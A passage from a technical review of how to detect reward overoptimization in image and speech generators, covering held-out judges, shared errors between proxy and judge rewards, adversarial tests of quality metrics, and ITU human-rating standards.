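The measured peaks fitted this prediction closely. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M. These results are strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that they follow √log M rather than log M.

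Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, drawing each one at random so that pairs with similar scores were often labeled incorrectly. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The slow growth persisted, with a slightly looser fit. This test would be impossible with human data, because nobody knows which human labels are wrong.

The strength of the synthetic set-up is that researchers can change one factor at a time, such as the noise, the amount of data or the size of the proxy, and measure its effect against a gold score they know at every point on the curve. These experiments can show how overoptimization depends on those factors, but not where quality peaks for people or whether a particular reward such as HPS has passed its peak. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Those tests may give different results, because a judge model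 applies one fixed rule, which another network can learn fairly well, whereas a panel's choices come from many people with different tastes.

### When the judge stays out of training

The held-out set-up starts from a reward that developers use in practice. Researchers optimize a generator against it, save checkpoints, and score them with a second model that the optimization never used. This tests a real proxy with its faults, but researchers must now assume that the second model measures true quality.

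Language-model researchers have often used GPT-4 as the gold standard. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train directly on preferences, which gave them no separate proxy reward to plot. They asked GPT-4 whether a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset, and used the win rate in place of a gold score. The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When that movement was only loosely limited, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d.

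Image studies also use this kind of plot. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tracked a proxy score and a gold score while training image generators with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The gold score fell continuously as the proxy score rose. They traced this to a rule meant to limit oversized updates, which rarely restrained updates towards high-scoring images. After they fixed the rule, the proxy score reached a similar level while the gold score held steady.

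Liu, Yang and colleagues used this design in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (February 2026) to test DiNa-LRM, a reward model they had built from an image generator. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, using either DiNa-LRM or the newer preference model HPSv3 as the proxy, and held out PickScore as the "golden" score. Over 150 steps with DiNa-LRM, PickScore rose with the proxy. In longer runs, PickScore stalled or fell, and the generator began to add people who weren't in the prompts and drift towards an anime style.

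PickScore was therefore useful as a warning, but calling it the gold standard is harder to justify, because it predicts human choices less accurately than the proxies it was used to check. Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over four test sets, PickScore picked the human favourite in 69.5% of pairs, DiNa-LRM in 71.5% and HPSv3 in 74.8%. One of those sets comes from the same collection as DiNa-LRM's training data. Without it, PickScore and DiNa-LRM are nearly equal, at 70.7% and 70.3%, and HPSv3 is still the most accurate.

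In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) used five "unseen" metrics instead of one. They trained the same generator on GenEval, which checks for requested objects and arrangements, and in a separate experiment on how accurately it rendered text. Their method, also called GARDO, applies a KL penalty only to suspicious images, meaning those that outrank most of their batch on the proxy but rank much lower on two other models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. About 10% of images receive the penalty.

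Aesthetic and ImageReward are also two of the five unseen metrics. The training doesn't maximize them directly, but it does hold back images that they score badly, so they are not independent evidence of quality. The results after 2,000 steps on GenEval look different once the metrics are separated by role:

| Metric | Role in GARDO | Before training | Ordinary training, no penalty | GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
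| GenEval | Proxy | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic | Steers the penalty | 5.07 | 4.80 | 5.09 |
| ImageReward | Steers the penalty | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | Held out | 22.40 | 21.92 | 22.34 |
| CLIPScore | Held out | 28.2 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| HPSv3 | Held out | 9.70 | 6.73 | 9.27 |

GARDO beats ordinary training on all three metrics not used in training, which is good evidence that it reduces the damage. It is less clear whether it avoids damage altogether, since PickScore and HPSv3 both ended below their starting values. But on the text-rendering task, all three metrics ended slightly above their starting values after 600 steps.

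Another difficulty appears in the column for ordinary training, where four of the five metrics fell but CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, rose. A study that used CLIPScore as its only gold standard would have reported an improvement.

### How shared errors move the peak

Suppose people's average quality follows the example curve,

Q(d) = d − 0.25d²

and that the proxy gives too much credit for saturated colour, among other faults. Optimization makes the pictures more saturated. If the judge has the same fault, its score includes a bonus that grows as the optimization proceeds. Let that bonus be 0.5 per unit of d:

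J(d) = d − 0.25d² + 0.5d = 1.5d − 0.25d²

Q still peaks at d = 2, but J, whose slope is 1.5 − 0.5d, doesn't peak until d = 3. With best-of-n sampling, Q peaks at about 147 samples and J at about 22,000.

| d | Approximate n | People's quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 | 2.00 |

A developer who trusted the judge would generate 22,000 pictures and get only the quality that six would have given. A study that relied on the judge and stopped at 1,000 samples (d = 2.43) would find no overoptimization, although quality as rated by people had already begun to fall. At d = 4, people would see no improvement over the original generator, but the judge's score would still equal its value at the true peak.

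In general, if quality follows αd − βd² and the shared error adds s·d to the judge's score, that score peaks at d = (α + s)/(2β). Stopping there instead of at the true peak lowers quality by s²/(4β), which is 0.25 here. Because the loss is proportional to s², halving the shared error would reduce the loss to a quarter.

Errors unrelated to the proxy's do much less harm. Write the judge's score for a single picture as its quality plus an error f. Best-of-n chooses pictures by proxy reward alone, so if f is independent of both the proxy reward and quality, the choice favours neither positive nor negative values of f. The average judge score of the chosen pictures is then

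E[J | chosen] = E[Q | chosen] + E[f]

The last term is the same at every n, so it disappears when the starting generator's score is set to 0. This leaves an unbiased estimate of the quality curve, with the peak in the right place. The errors still make individual scores unreliable, but averaging reduces this noise. If f has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 separately judged pictures has a standard error of 0.01.

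So a less accurate judge whose errors are independent of the proxy's can locate the peak better than a more accurate judge that shares the proxy's errors. PickScore's lower accuracy alone doesn't rule it out as a check on DiNa-LRM.

But independence is hard to satisfy, especially when training changes the generator. The judge's average error has to stay constant as the pictures become less like its training data. The error could also drift downwards, for instance if the judge gives low scores to any unfamiliar style. With a drift of −0.25 per unit of d, the judge's scores would peak at d = 1.5, equivalent to best-of-n with n of about 25, and the developer would stop too early, at a quality of 0.94.

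If the judge's error only inflates its score as optimization proceeds, a falling score means that quality is falling even faster. A rising score is inconclusive, because the rise may come entirely from error that the judge shares with the reward being optimized. Held-out judges are therefore better at confirming overoptimization than at ruling it out, as long as there is no reason to suspect that the judge increasingly underrates outputs.

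### Where shared errors come from

The clearest evidence on shared backbones comes from Eisenstein and colleagues' work on language models. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, using the same preference data but different seeds. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For medium-sized models on summaries, accuracy averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

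The researchers used one reward model to pick the best of n answers and scored its picks with the others. Reward models that shared its pretraining run gave those picks significantly higher scores than reward models from other runs did, even at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. The two groups differed only in their pretraining seed, and the gap between them did not show up in ordinary test accuracy.

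Many image rewards share a backbone as well as a pretraining recipe. Liu and colleagues class PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward together as descendants of CLIP-style models, whereas HPSv3 starts from the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. If three CLIP-based rewards agree about an image, they may all have the same error. When the proxy is HPSv2, using HPSv3 as the gold standard avoids the shared backbone better than using PickScore, though a different backbone doesn't guarantee different errors.

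Shared preference data is a separate problem. Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as their proxies. They warned that its errors might be correlated with the proxies' errors, and added a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Splitting the preference data between proxy and judge only partly solves the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then optimized against one and measured with the other. The two scores diverged, but both models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the overoptimization.

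The proxy and the judge can learn the same biases from separate datasets if similar people labelled both. If raters tend to choose the more attractive face, as Mannering and colleagues found, both models can learn to reward attractive faces without sharing any training images. Replacing the judge with a new panel of similar people would not remove that error, but changing the question or the viewing time might.

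Two rewards can also measure the same narrow part of quality. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* optimized a generator for CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its prompt. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and ICT, another reward for fit to the text, by 6.2%, but two preference rewards, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The training looks successful with ICT as the gold standard but overoptimized with HP.

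ICT predicted human choices correctly 87.6% of the time and HP 88.5%, so their accuracy is too similar to show which one to trust. The pictures may have matched their prompts better while becoming less pleasant to look at, or CLIP and ICT may have overrated the same features. When rewards conflict like this, the researchers count the images that beat the original generator's on every reward. This is stricter than averaging the rewards, but it fails when all of them share an error. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model in a group gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

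### Estimating the overlap

A developer could use Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment as a template for measuring the effect of a shared backbone. They could train two judges on the same preference data, one from the proxy's backbone and one from another, and have both score the proxy's chosen outputs at several distances. If the first judge's curve rises further above the second's as distance grows, the difference in slope estimates how much the shared backbone adds to s. The comparison doesn't measure errors that both judges learned from the data.

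A measure that takes fewer resources is the correlation between the proxy's ranking of outputs and the judge's. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with weak KL penalties, and it was lower between models from different pretraining runs. Such a fall shows that at least one model is being used outside the range where it is reliable. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the two models may both be right or may share the same errors.

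Separating shared truth from shared error takes some human ratings. Put the proxy, the judge and the ratings on the same scale, and write the proxy's score as Q + e and the judge's as Q + f. The obvious method is to subtract the panel's average from each and see whether the remainders move together. That method overstates the overlap, because the panel's own noise enters both remainders. The remedy is to split the panel at random into halves with averages H₁ and H₂. If the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the models' errors,

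Cov(P − H₁, J − H₂) = Cov(e, f)

where P is the proxy's score. Suppose the true covariance is 0.05 and the noise in a panel's average has a variance of 0.2. Subtracting the same average twice would give 0.25, five times too much, while the split panel gives 0.05 on average.

The images for this test should come from optimized checkpoints as well as the original generator, because errors that are uncorrelated on ordinary images may be correlated on optimized ones. An overall covariance can also miss a rare fault, which is easier to find with pairs built to expose a particular blind spot. The same human ratings can later help correct the judge's curve.

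### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

Some researchers test several candidate judges against people before using one. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* for a system that turns a table of data into charts with written comments. Like image generation, this task has no answer key. They wrote easy, moderate and harsh judging instructions for GPT-4o. For each set of instructions, they took the reports at the bottom, the top and three evenly spaced points of its score range, and four people experienced in data visualization compared the reports in pairs.

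Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The harsh judge had the highest average τ on both datasets, 0.55 and 0.65, which correspond to the same order in about 78% and 83% of pairs. The next best judge scored 0.45 and 0.55. These leads are too small to establish that the harsh judge is better, because each ranking had only five reports and the standard deviation across the four people was 0.30.

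Gan and colleagues then used the harsh instructions to evaluate a method that discards weak candidates at each stage. The average score rose from 61.6 to 65.9 out of 100. For this experiment, however, they replaced GPT-4o with a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, so they had measured agreement for a different judge. GPT-4.1-nano also decided which candidates to discard, which made it both proxy and judge, so some of the gain could come from shared errors.

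The test reports were also easier to rank than the ones that mattered most, because they ranged from the worst to the best. Optimization produces outputs that are mostly good and differ in small ways. When the four people later compared reports from across the experiment, their rankings converged among the highest-scoring ones, which they found hard to tell apart. A judge for an image generator should therefore be tested on pairs from neighbouring checkpoints near the suspected peak, using the same model version and instructions as the final measurement.

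## Checking a judge on pairs whose right answer is known

People struggle to rank outputs that are all good, so an easier way to test a judge is to use pairs whose order the researchers already know, which nobody has to rate. For example, if they blur a sharp photograph, the original is better, and a judge that gives the blurred copy a higher score is wrong. The result is the share of pairs the judge orders correctly, counting a tie as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

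Image researchers devised tests like this for collections too large for people to rate. *dipIQ* (2019) used three of them on a database of 4,744 photographs and 94,880 distorted copies. One measures how well a metric's scores separate the originals from the copies, and another checks whether the scores fall as a given distortion of a picture gets stronger. The third compares different pictures whose quality clearly differs, but its answers are less reliable. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) explains that other metrics select those pairs by comparing each image with its original, so their errors can make some of the supposedly right answers wrong.

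Generators trained on a perceptual reward don't usually fail by adding a standard distortion, so researchers also need to test the judge on harder pairs. They can make a change that nobody can perceive, add or remove a clear defect, or look for two items on which two metrics disagree as much as possible.

### Changes that nobody can perceive

If two images look identical, they are equally good to a viewer, and any difference between their scores is an error. No formula reliably predicts whether people will see a difference, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) had 15 people check in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*. They tested four metrics that score an image without seeing its source. A program made many altered versions of each of 12 images, ranging from almost untouched to visibly changed, to try to shift a metric's score. Viewers saw each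 altered image and its starting image for one second apiece and judged whether they looked different. The researchers kept only changes below the just noticeable difference (JND), meaning here that viewers failed to see a difference 75% of the time, and from these took the version whose score had moved furthest.

For the 12 original images, each of the four metrics produced a ranking that had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking from human ratings. Adding the 12 altered copies lowered the correlations to between −0.18 and 0.24. Twelve original images are too few for precise figures, but all four metrics showed a similar drop.

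The altered images mostly misled only the metric they were made for. When the researchers scored them with the other three metrics, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in 43 of 48 combinations, so checking with a second metric would have caught most of these errors. The researchers also let the program raise each score with no limit on visible change. The resulting images had annoying distortions but higher scores, which is overoptimization on a single image.

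Inaudible changes to speech are harder to make, because even faint noise affects how good a recording sounds. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, started from 30 clean recordings and tried to lower their UTMOS scores without changing how they sounded. Fourteen listeners rated a sample of the results. The originals had an average UTMOS score of 4.30 and a human rating of 4.46. In one set of altered clips, UTMOS fell to 2.01 but the human rating only to 3.50. Even that smaller drop shows that listeners could hear the changes.

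The opposite search, which damages the sound while holding the score steady, matters more for a reward. Huang and Toda used it to produce severely degraded speech that UTMOS still scored close to the original. Their 14 listeners didn't rate these clips, so the evidence is the researchers' own listening and PESQ, an older measure that compares speech with a clean original. PESQ is a reasonable stand-in here because, in the listening test, its averages for each type of clip had a correlation of 0.96 with the listeners' averages. Random noise lowered both PESQ and UTMOS, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Finding it took a search guided by the score, and training a generator on UTMOS is also such a search.

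### Choosing the reference and the attacker

A generator trained on a MOS predictor is rewarded for raising the predictor's score. Alavi and Williamson measured how easily an optimizer can do that with four common predictors. They trained a small network to raise the predictor's score by making changes of a fixed size to speech. The network received only the scores. They counted a result as a hack if the score rose by more than 0.3 points on the five-point scale while at least one measure of intelligibility, distortion, similarity to the original recording or transcription errors got clearly worse.

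The attacker worked inside a neural codec, a pair of networks that compresses sound into a list of numbers and rebuilds it. The codec changes the sound slightly even when the attacker does nothing, and the predictor may reward or punish that change. Write R for the predictor's score, x for the raw recording, x̂ for the same recording after the codec alone, and y for the altered version. Then

R(y) − R(x) = [R(y) − R(x̂)] + [R(x̂) − R(x)]

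Only the first bracket comes from the attack. A study that compares y with x also counts the second, so the correct reference is the processed but unperturbed sound, x̂. For one defence, a predictor retrained on examples from several kinds of attack, the codec alone raised the score by 0.95, more than three times the threshold for a hack. The predictor's hack rate was 0.31 against the raw recording and 0.08 against the correct reference. For NISQA, the wrong reference had the opposite effect, slightly lowering the hack rate from 0.90 to 0.84. An image test needs the same precaution if the image is resized or compressed after it is changed and before it is judged.

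Testing with a single attacker can also mislead, because training involves chance. Alavi and Williamson trained five attackers against one fixed predictor, changing only the random seed, and their success rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.38. A developer who had trained only the attacker that scored 0.00 would have declared the predictor safe. The average isn't much better as a guide, since someone who wants a higher score can train several attackers and keep the best. Alavi and Williamson therefore recommend reporting the worst case, though a stronger attacker could succeed even more often.

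For the four common predictors, the differences between attackers were small compared with the differences between predictors:

| Predictor | Average hack rate | Worst of five attackers | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

A developer choosing among these for a reward has good reason to avoid NISQA, but weaker reason to choose UTMOS. UTMOS's low rate reflects its resistance to one kind of attack, since Alavi and Williamson's attackers had no access to its gradients and made only mild changes. Huang and Toda's search, which could use UTMOS's gradients, found badly degraded speech with high scores. Alavi and Williamson also ran a gradient-based attack on SSL-MOS, and it succeeded on nearly every clip.

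Alavi and Williamson also ran no listening test, which they list as a limitation. By their own measures, the hacks against SSL-MOS hardly changed the sound, with UTMOS falling by 0.004 on average and DNSMOS by 0.048. Their hack rates measure how often a score rises without justification, not whether the speech becomes noticeably worse.

### Adding or removing a clear defect

A visible defect gives pairs of the opposite kind, in which the two scores ought to differ. Hong and colleagues built such pairs to settle a question that their training runs had left open. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps in four ways:

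- on HPS, the preference model;
- on GDino, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt;
- on ORM, a vision-language model tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt;
- on HPS and GDino together.

They tracked eight metrics during training, and these moved in opposite directions. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for correct objects and fit to the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM raised the score it used but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and the technical-quality metric DeQA. PickScore and two other general metrics did not rise steadily under any reward. Combining HPS and GDino gave smaller, steadier gains, but the pictures stayed over-saturated.

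The pictures were more informative than the conflicting metrics. Besides duplicated limbs, all four rewards produced other structural defects, such as bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, each pair sharing a prompt. In each pair, people had marked one image as free of artifacts and the other as containing them.

| Metric | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Result |
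|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.40 |

With 202 pairs, a metric that guessed at random would usually score between 0.43 and 0.57. HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than chance at this task. Aesthetic Score and the quality metric MANIQA favour the flawed image slightly more often than chance would explain.

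UnifiedReward and ImageReward have similar results, but when UnifiedReward gave the two images different scores, it was right in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for ImageReward. UnifiedReward would therefore be more useful for warning of defects than its 0.65 suggests. It would still make a poor reward, because it scored both images the same on 92 pairs, where a generator would have gained nothing by avoiding the defect.

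The two images in a pair also differ in composition and colour, so HPS may have lowered the flawed picture's score for its defect but raised it more for its colours. HPS would still be flawed as a reward, since a generator could use colour to offset defects in the same way, but the cause of the error is unclear. A cleaner design changes only one region of an image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SalArt-VQA*, made 119 pairs this way by repainting a hand or another body part in a generated picture until it had an obvious defect.

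In their main test, 20 vision-language models judged whether images contained a defect. The set had 475 images with obvious defects and 356 ordinary photographs of similar scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99% of the defective images but also 50% of the photographs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged none of the photographs but missed more than half of the defects, and GPT-5.4 missed 95% of the defects. Three human raters were almost perfect on both kinds of image. If the test had included only defective images, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have ranked first by a wide margin, although the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made fewer mistakes overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often flagged a defective image without correctly identifying the defect. It detected the defect, located it in words and with a box, and described it correctly in only 53% of the defective images.

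Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no reduces the problem of false alarms, because a model that flags every image can still give the flawed one a higher probability of having a flaw. Hong and colleagues did this with their own metric, ArtifactReward. They asked a small vision-language model whether an image had unrealistic artifacts, used the probability of "no" as the score, and automatically rewrote the question to separate about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward reached 0.80 on the pairs, but they don't report keeping those pairs separate from the tuning images, so that figure may be too high.

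Training with ArtifactReward provides better evidence. GPT-4o rated the realism of pictures from the larger Janus-Pro at 0.55 before training, 0.47 after training on HPS alone, and 0.66 after training on HPS and ArtifactReward together. The aesthetic rating was 0.65 with HPS alone and 0.58 with both rewards, a drop that Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

A pair of visibly different pictures can also have a known right answer if the difference is irrelevant to the question. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked eight vision-language models how well 500 pictures matched their prompts. They then brightened the pictures, added black borders, drew boxes around the objects or wrote the prompt across the image. These changes do not make a picture of two balloons a better match for a prompt asking for three, but every model gave higher average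 scores to some of the altered sets. Boxes raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, though many other gains were only a few per cent. Neither telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes nor having it choose between two pictures made much difference.

### Why a panel of metrics can miss the same fault

The two image experiments seem to support opposite conclusions about adding a second metric. Zhang, Li and colleagues' imperceptible changes misled one metric at a time, so a second metric helps. Most of Hong and colleagues' metrics missed the same structural defects. The results probably differ because the errors have different sources. There is no particular reason why a change fitted to one network's quirks should affect another network. A bent racket goes undetected because none of these metrics was designed to check whether objects are structurally sound. GDino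 detects whether a racket is present, ORM compares the picture with the prompt, and HPS predicts which picture people would prefer overall.

One of the published pairs, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", shows how this makes a panel of judges fail. HPS scored the flawed picture higher, 0.290 to 0.227. ORM also scored it higher, 1.0 to 0.6, and GDino gave both pictures 0.9. The flawed picture wins or ties whether a developer takes the average, the majority or the lowest rank.

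Adding more metrics of the same kind helps little. If three metrics are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 76% of the time. If each is right 53% of the time, the vote is right about 54% of the time. Real metrics share errors, as a proxy and its judge do, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

Speech has a similar problem. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) divided what listeners perceive in synthetic speech into ten dimensions and found that MOS predictors mainly track acoustic quality. Language models that take audio as input detected the other dimensions inconsistently, depending on the wording of the prompt. Alavi and Williamson saw the effect in training when they tuned a noise-removal network on SSL-MOS. The reward rose by 0.26 while PESQ fell by 0.23. When they used a version of SSL-MOS retrained to resist attacks, the reward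 rose just as much and PESQ barely changed. In both cases NISQA and UTMOS rose and DNSMOS fell, so a panel of those three would not have distinguished the two outcomes.

### Making two metrics disagree

The designs so far need someone to think of a fault first. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, instead use the metrics to find the pairs. They hold one metric's score fixed and search for the two images whose scores on the other metric differ most. People then say which image is better. If they easily agree, the fixed metric has failed, because it rated two clearly different images as equal. The researchers then swap the metrics and repeat the search.

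Their simplest example concerns the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. In one model, contrast is the difference in brightness. In the other, it is that difference divided by the brightness of the background. A square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 90 both have a difference of 10, but the ratio is 1 for the first and 0.11 for the second. If viewers clearly see more contrast in the first, the difference model is wrong. The models would rarely disagree this much on two randomly chosen squares.

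Wang and Simoncelli applied the method to two measures of how far an image departs from its original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, while SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. They made 200 pairs from 10 photographs with 10 levels of added noise, holding one of the measures fixed within each pair. They showed each pair twice to five people, one of whom was an author. Nobody could tell the images in a pair apart when there was little noise. As noise increased, viewers agreed about which image was better when mean squared error was fixed, but at high noise levels they disagreed with one another when SSIM was fixed. SSIM therefore did better, though some pairs with equal SSIM scores also differed visibly.

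The same method can test a judge against a proxy. A developer would hold the judge's score fixed, find the images with the highest and lowest proxy reward, and have people compare them. If people clearly prefer one image, the judge's score doesn't reflect something that varies with the proxy's score. If they see no difference, the result is weaker evidence, because the search may not have reached the most revealing pair.

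Images built from scratch to separate two metrics can look very unnatural, and a developer may not care how a judge scores pictures that no generator would make. Ma et al. avoid this in *Group MAD Competition* by comparing 16 metrics on the pairs they disagree about most, chosen from the same existing collection that *dipIQ* used. For a study of overoptimization, the outputs of the saved checkpoints would be a better collection.

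### What a pass is worth

A judge that fails one of these tests is unsuitable for detecting that fault. If it passes, it has no known blind spot among the faults tested. If it orders all 200 of 200 pairs correctly, its error rate on pairs of the same kind is probably below 1.5%, but its error rate on other faults remains unknown. Wang and Simoncelli likewise note that their method can prove a model wrong but not right, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary comparisons with human ratings.

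A judge that passes the test may still miss kinds of fault that the test doesn't cover. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) had people look for visible distortion in pairs of images from before and after training, in two sets of 300 judgements. They saw none in either image in 87% of judgements in one set and 84% in the other. The researchers concluded that the training had damaged the meaning of the pictures and not their rendering, so a judge that caught every mangled hand in a test could still have missed the damage.

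Random tests can also miss rare faults that an optimizer would select for. If a proxy overrates one output in 1,000 so badly that it outranks every sound one, a random test of 200 outputs would include no flawed outputs 82% of the time. Best-of-n selection with n = 1,000 would choose a flawed output for about 63% of prompts, and a judge with the same weakness would approve them.

Training a judge on the faults it missed doesn't make it safe either. Alavi and Williamson retrained SSL-MOS for three rounds on the hacks their attackers had found. The attacker from the first round never succeeded again, but new attackers working through a different codec had a success rate of about 0.13 against the retrained predictor, compared with 0.07 against the original. The retrained predictor gave a noise-removal network 3.72 before tuning and 2.77 after the network had learned to exploit the original SSL-MOS.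 But it gave 3.99 to the network tuned on the retrained predictor's own scores.

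## Running the human test: methods, standards and context

Because a judge model can pass every such test and still miss a fault, a study of overoptimization needs people to judge at least some of its checkpoints. Engineers have used panels of human judges for decades to test broadcasts, telephone lines and compressed pictures. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes most of the standards for these panels. Much of its advice also works for generated pictures and speech, but some of it assumes there is an original to compare with, and output generated from a prompt has none.

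### Choosing a method

Suppose a developer wants to compare six versions of one speech generator: the starting model and five checkpoints. The simplest method is absolute category rating, the one behind the MOS, in which listeners rate one clip at a time, usually from Bad to Excellent. P.800, ITU's 1996 standard for telephone speech, describes it for the laboratory. P.808, or ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), adapts it for listeners online. Each version needs only one rating per listener and sentence, and the test needs no reference clip. But the scale is coarse, so a listener who finds one checkpoint slightly better than another will often give both the same rating. Listeners also have to remember how they rated earlier clips to use the scale consistently.

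Rating against a reference makes small changes easier to notice. The rater can see or hear the source first and then rate how annoying the change is. Alternatively, researchers can include the source in the session without labeling it, collect ordinary ratings for everything and subtract the source's score from each output's. This removes some of the effect of content, since a dull scene lowers both scores. A text-to-image generator has no source, but the starting model's picture for the same prompt can be used instead, so that the difference measures improvement over the starting model.

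In a forced choice, the rater sees two versions for the same prompt and must pick one. The rater doesn't need to remember a scale, and a slight preference still affects the result. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) used paired comparisons in *Quality Prediction on Deep Generative Images* because the defects of generated images were unfamiliar and they wanted raters to catch subtle differences in texture. Their 24 participants saw a reference at the top of a 65-inch television and two processed versions below it, in random left–right order.

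The drawback is the number of pairs, since six versions make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Ko and colleagues saved time with rules from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players mostly meet opponents with similar records. They also let people answer "no difference", so their test was not strictly a forced choice. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) cites evidence that a "not sure" option reduces mental effort without changing how answers depend on the size of the difference.

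The choice of options affects the definition of a just noticeable difference (JND). In a forced choice, it is the difference at which 75% of answers pick the better item. But Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, give the common definition in image testing as the distortion that people have a 50% chance of perceiving. If a rater perceives the difference half the time and guesses the rest of the time, the share of correct answers is

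0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

so the two definitions agree. With a "not sure" option, the analyst can get the same figure by splitting the undecided answers equally between the two items. A paper that reports JNDs should therefore explain which answers it allowed and how it counted them.

In a triplet comparison, the viewer sees a reference image between two versions of it and picks the version closer to the reference. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) developed a more sensitive form, now part of the JPEG AIC-3 standard, ISO/IEC's *Subjective quality assessment of high-fidelity images* (2026). Boosting enlarges the images, exaggerates their differences from the reference, and rapidly alternates each version with the reference so that any change flickers. The viewer then picks the version that flickers more.

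Flicker comparison is useful for a compression model whose output is nearly perfect. It doesn't work for two drawings of a red bicycle, because it requires a source that lines up with both pictures pixel by pixel. Even when there is a source, an improvement flickers just like a defect.

ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), or BS.1534, defines another test for audio called MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchors". A listener gets every version of an excerpt on one screen, switches between them freely and scores each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the reference and some anchors, which are copies with the high frequencies cut off. A low score for the hidden reference suggests that the listener wasn't paying attention, and the anchors tie part of the scale to known sounds.

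MUSHRA works well for comparing six versions of a sentence because the listener hears them side by side. But a synthetic reading can differ from the recording in pace and intonation without being worse. The muffled anchors also suit the problem poorly, because a generator trained on a MOS predictor may mispronounce words or develop an odd rhythm without sounding muffled.

Forced choice is the best default for comparing checkpoints of one generator. It focuses raters on the small differences that determine where the peak lies, and it needs no source. It can't show whether the winning checkpoint is any good, so a developer who needs to know that should add single-item ratings for a few versions.

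Any of these methods can include several questions. In P.835, ITU's *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems and terminals* (2026), listeners rate the voice, the background noise and the overall quality on separate scales. With a single scale, they are unsure how to rate a clear voice over a loud hiss. For a noise-removal model tuned on a perceptual reward, the separate scores would show whether reducing the noise had damaged the voice.

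Ko and colleagues asked people which image looked more natural, which better preserved the structure of the reference, and which better preserved its content. The correlations between the three sets of scores exceeded 0.99. The images ranged from lightly to very heavily compressed, so all three qualities may really have varied together. People may also have formed one impression and used it for every answer. Asking each question in a separate pass through the images would make the second explanation less likely.

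### What the standards prescribe

The most detailed instructions on rooms, screens and raters are in BT.500, ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). The counterpart for video on computers and phones is P.910, ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026). These are the editions in force in 2026:

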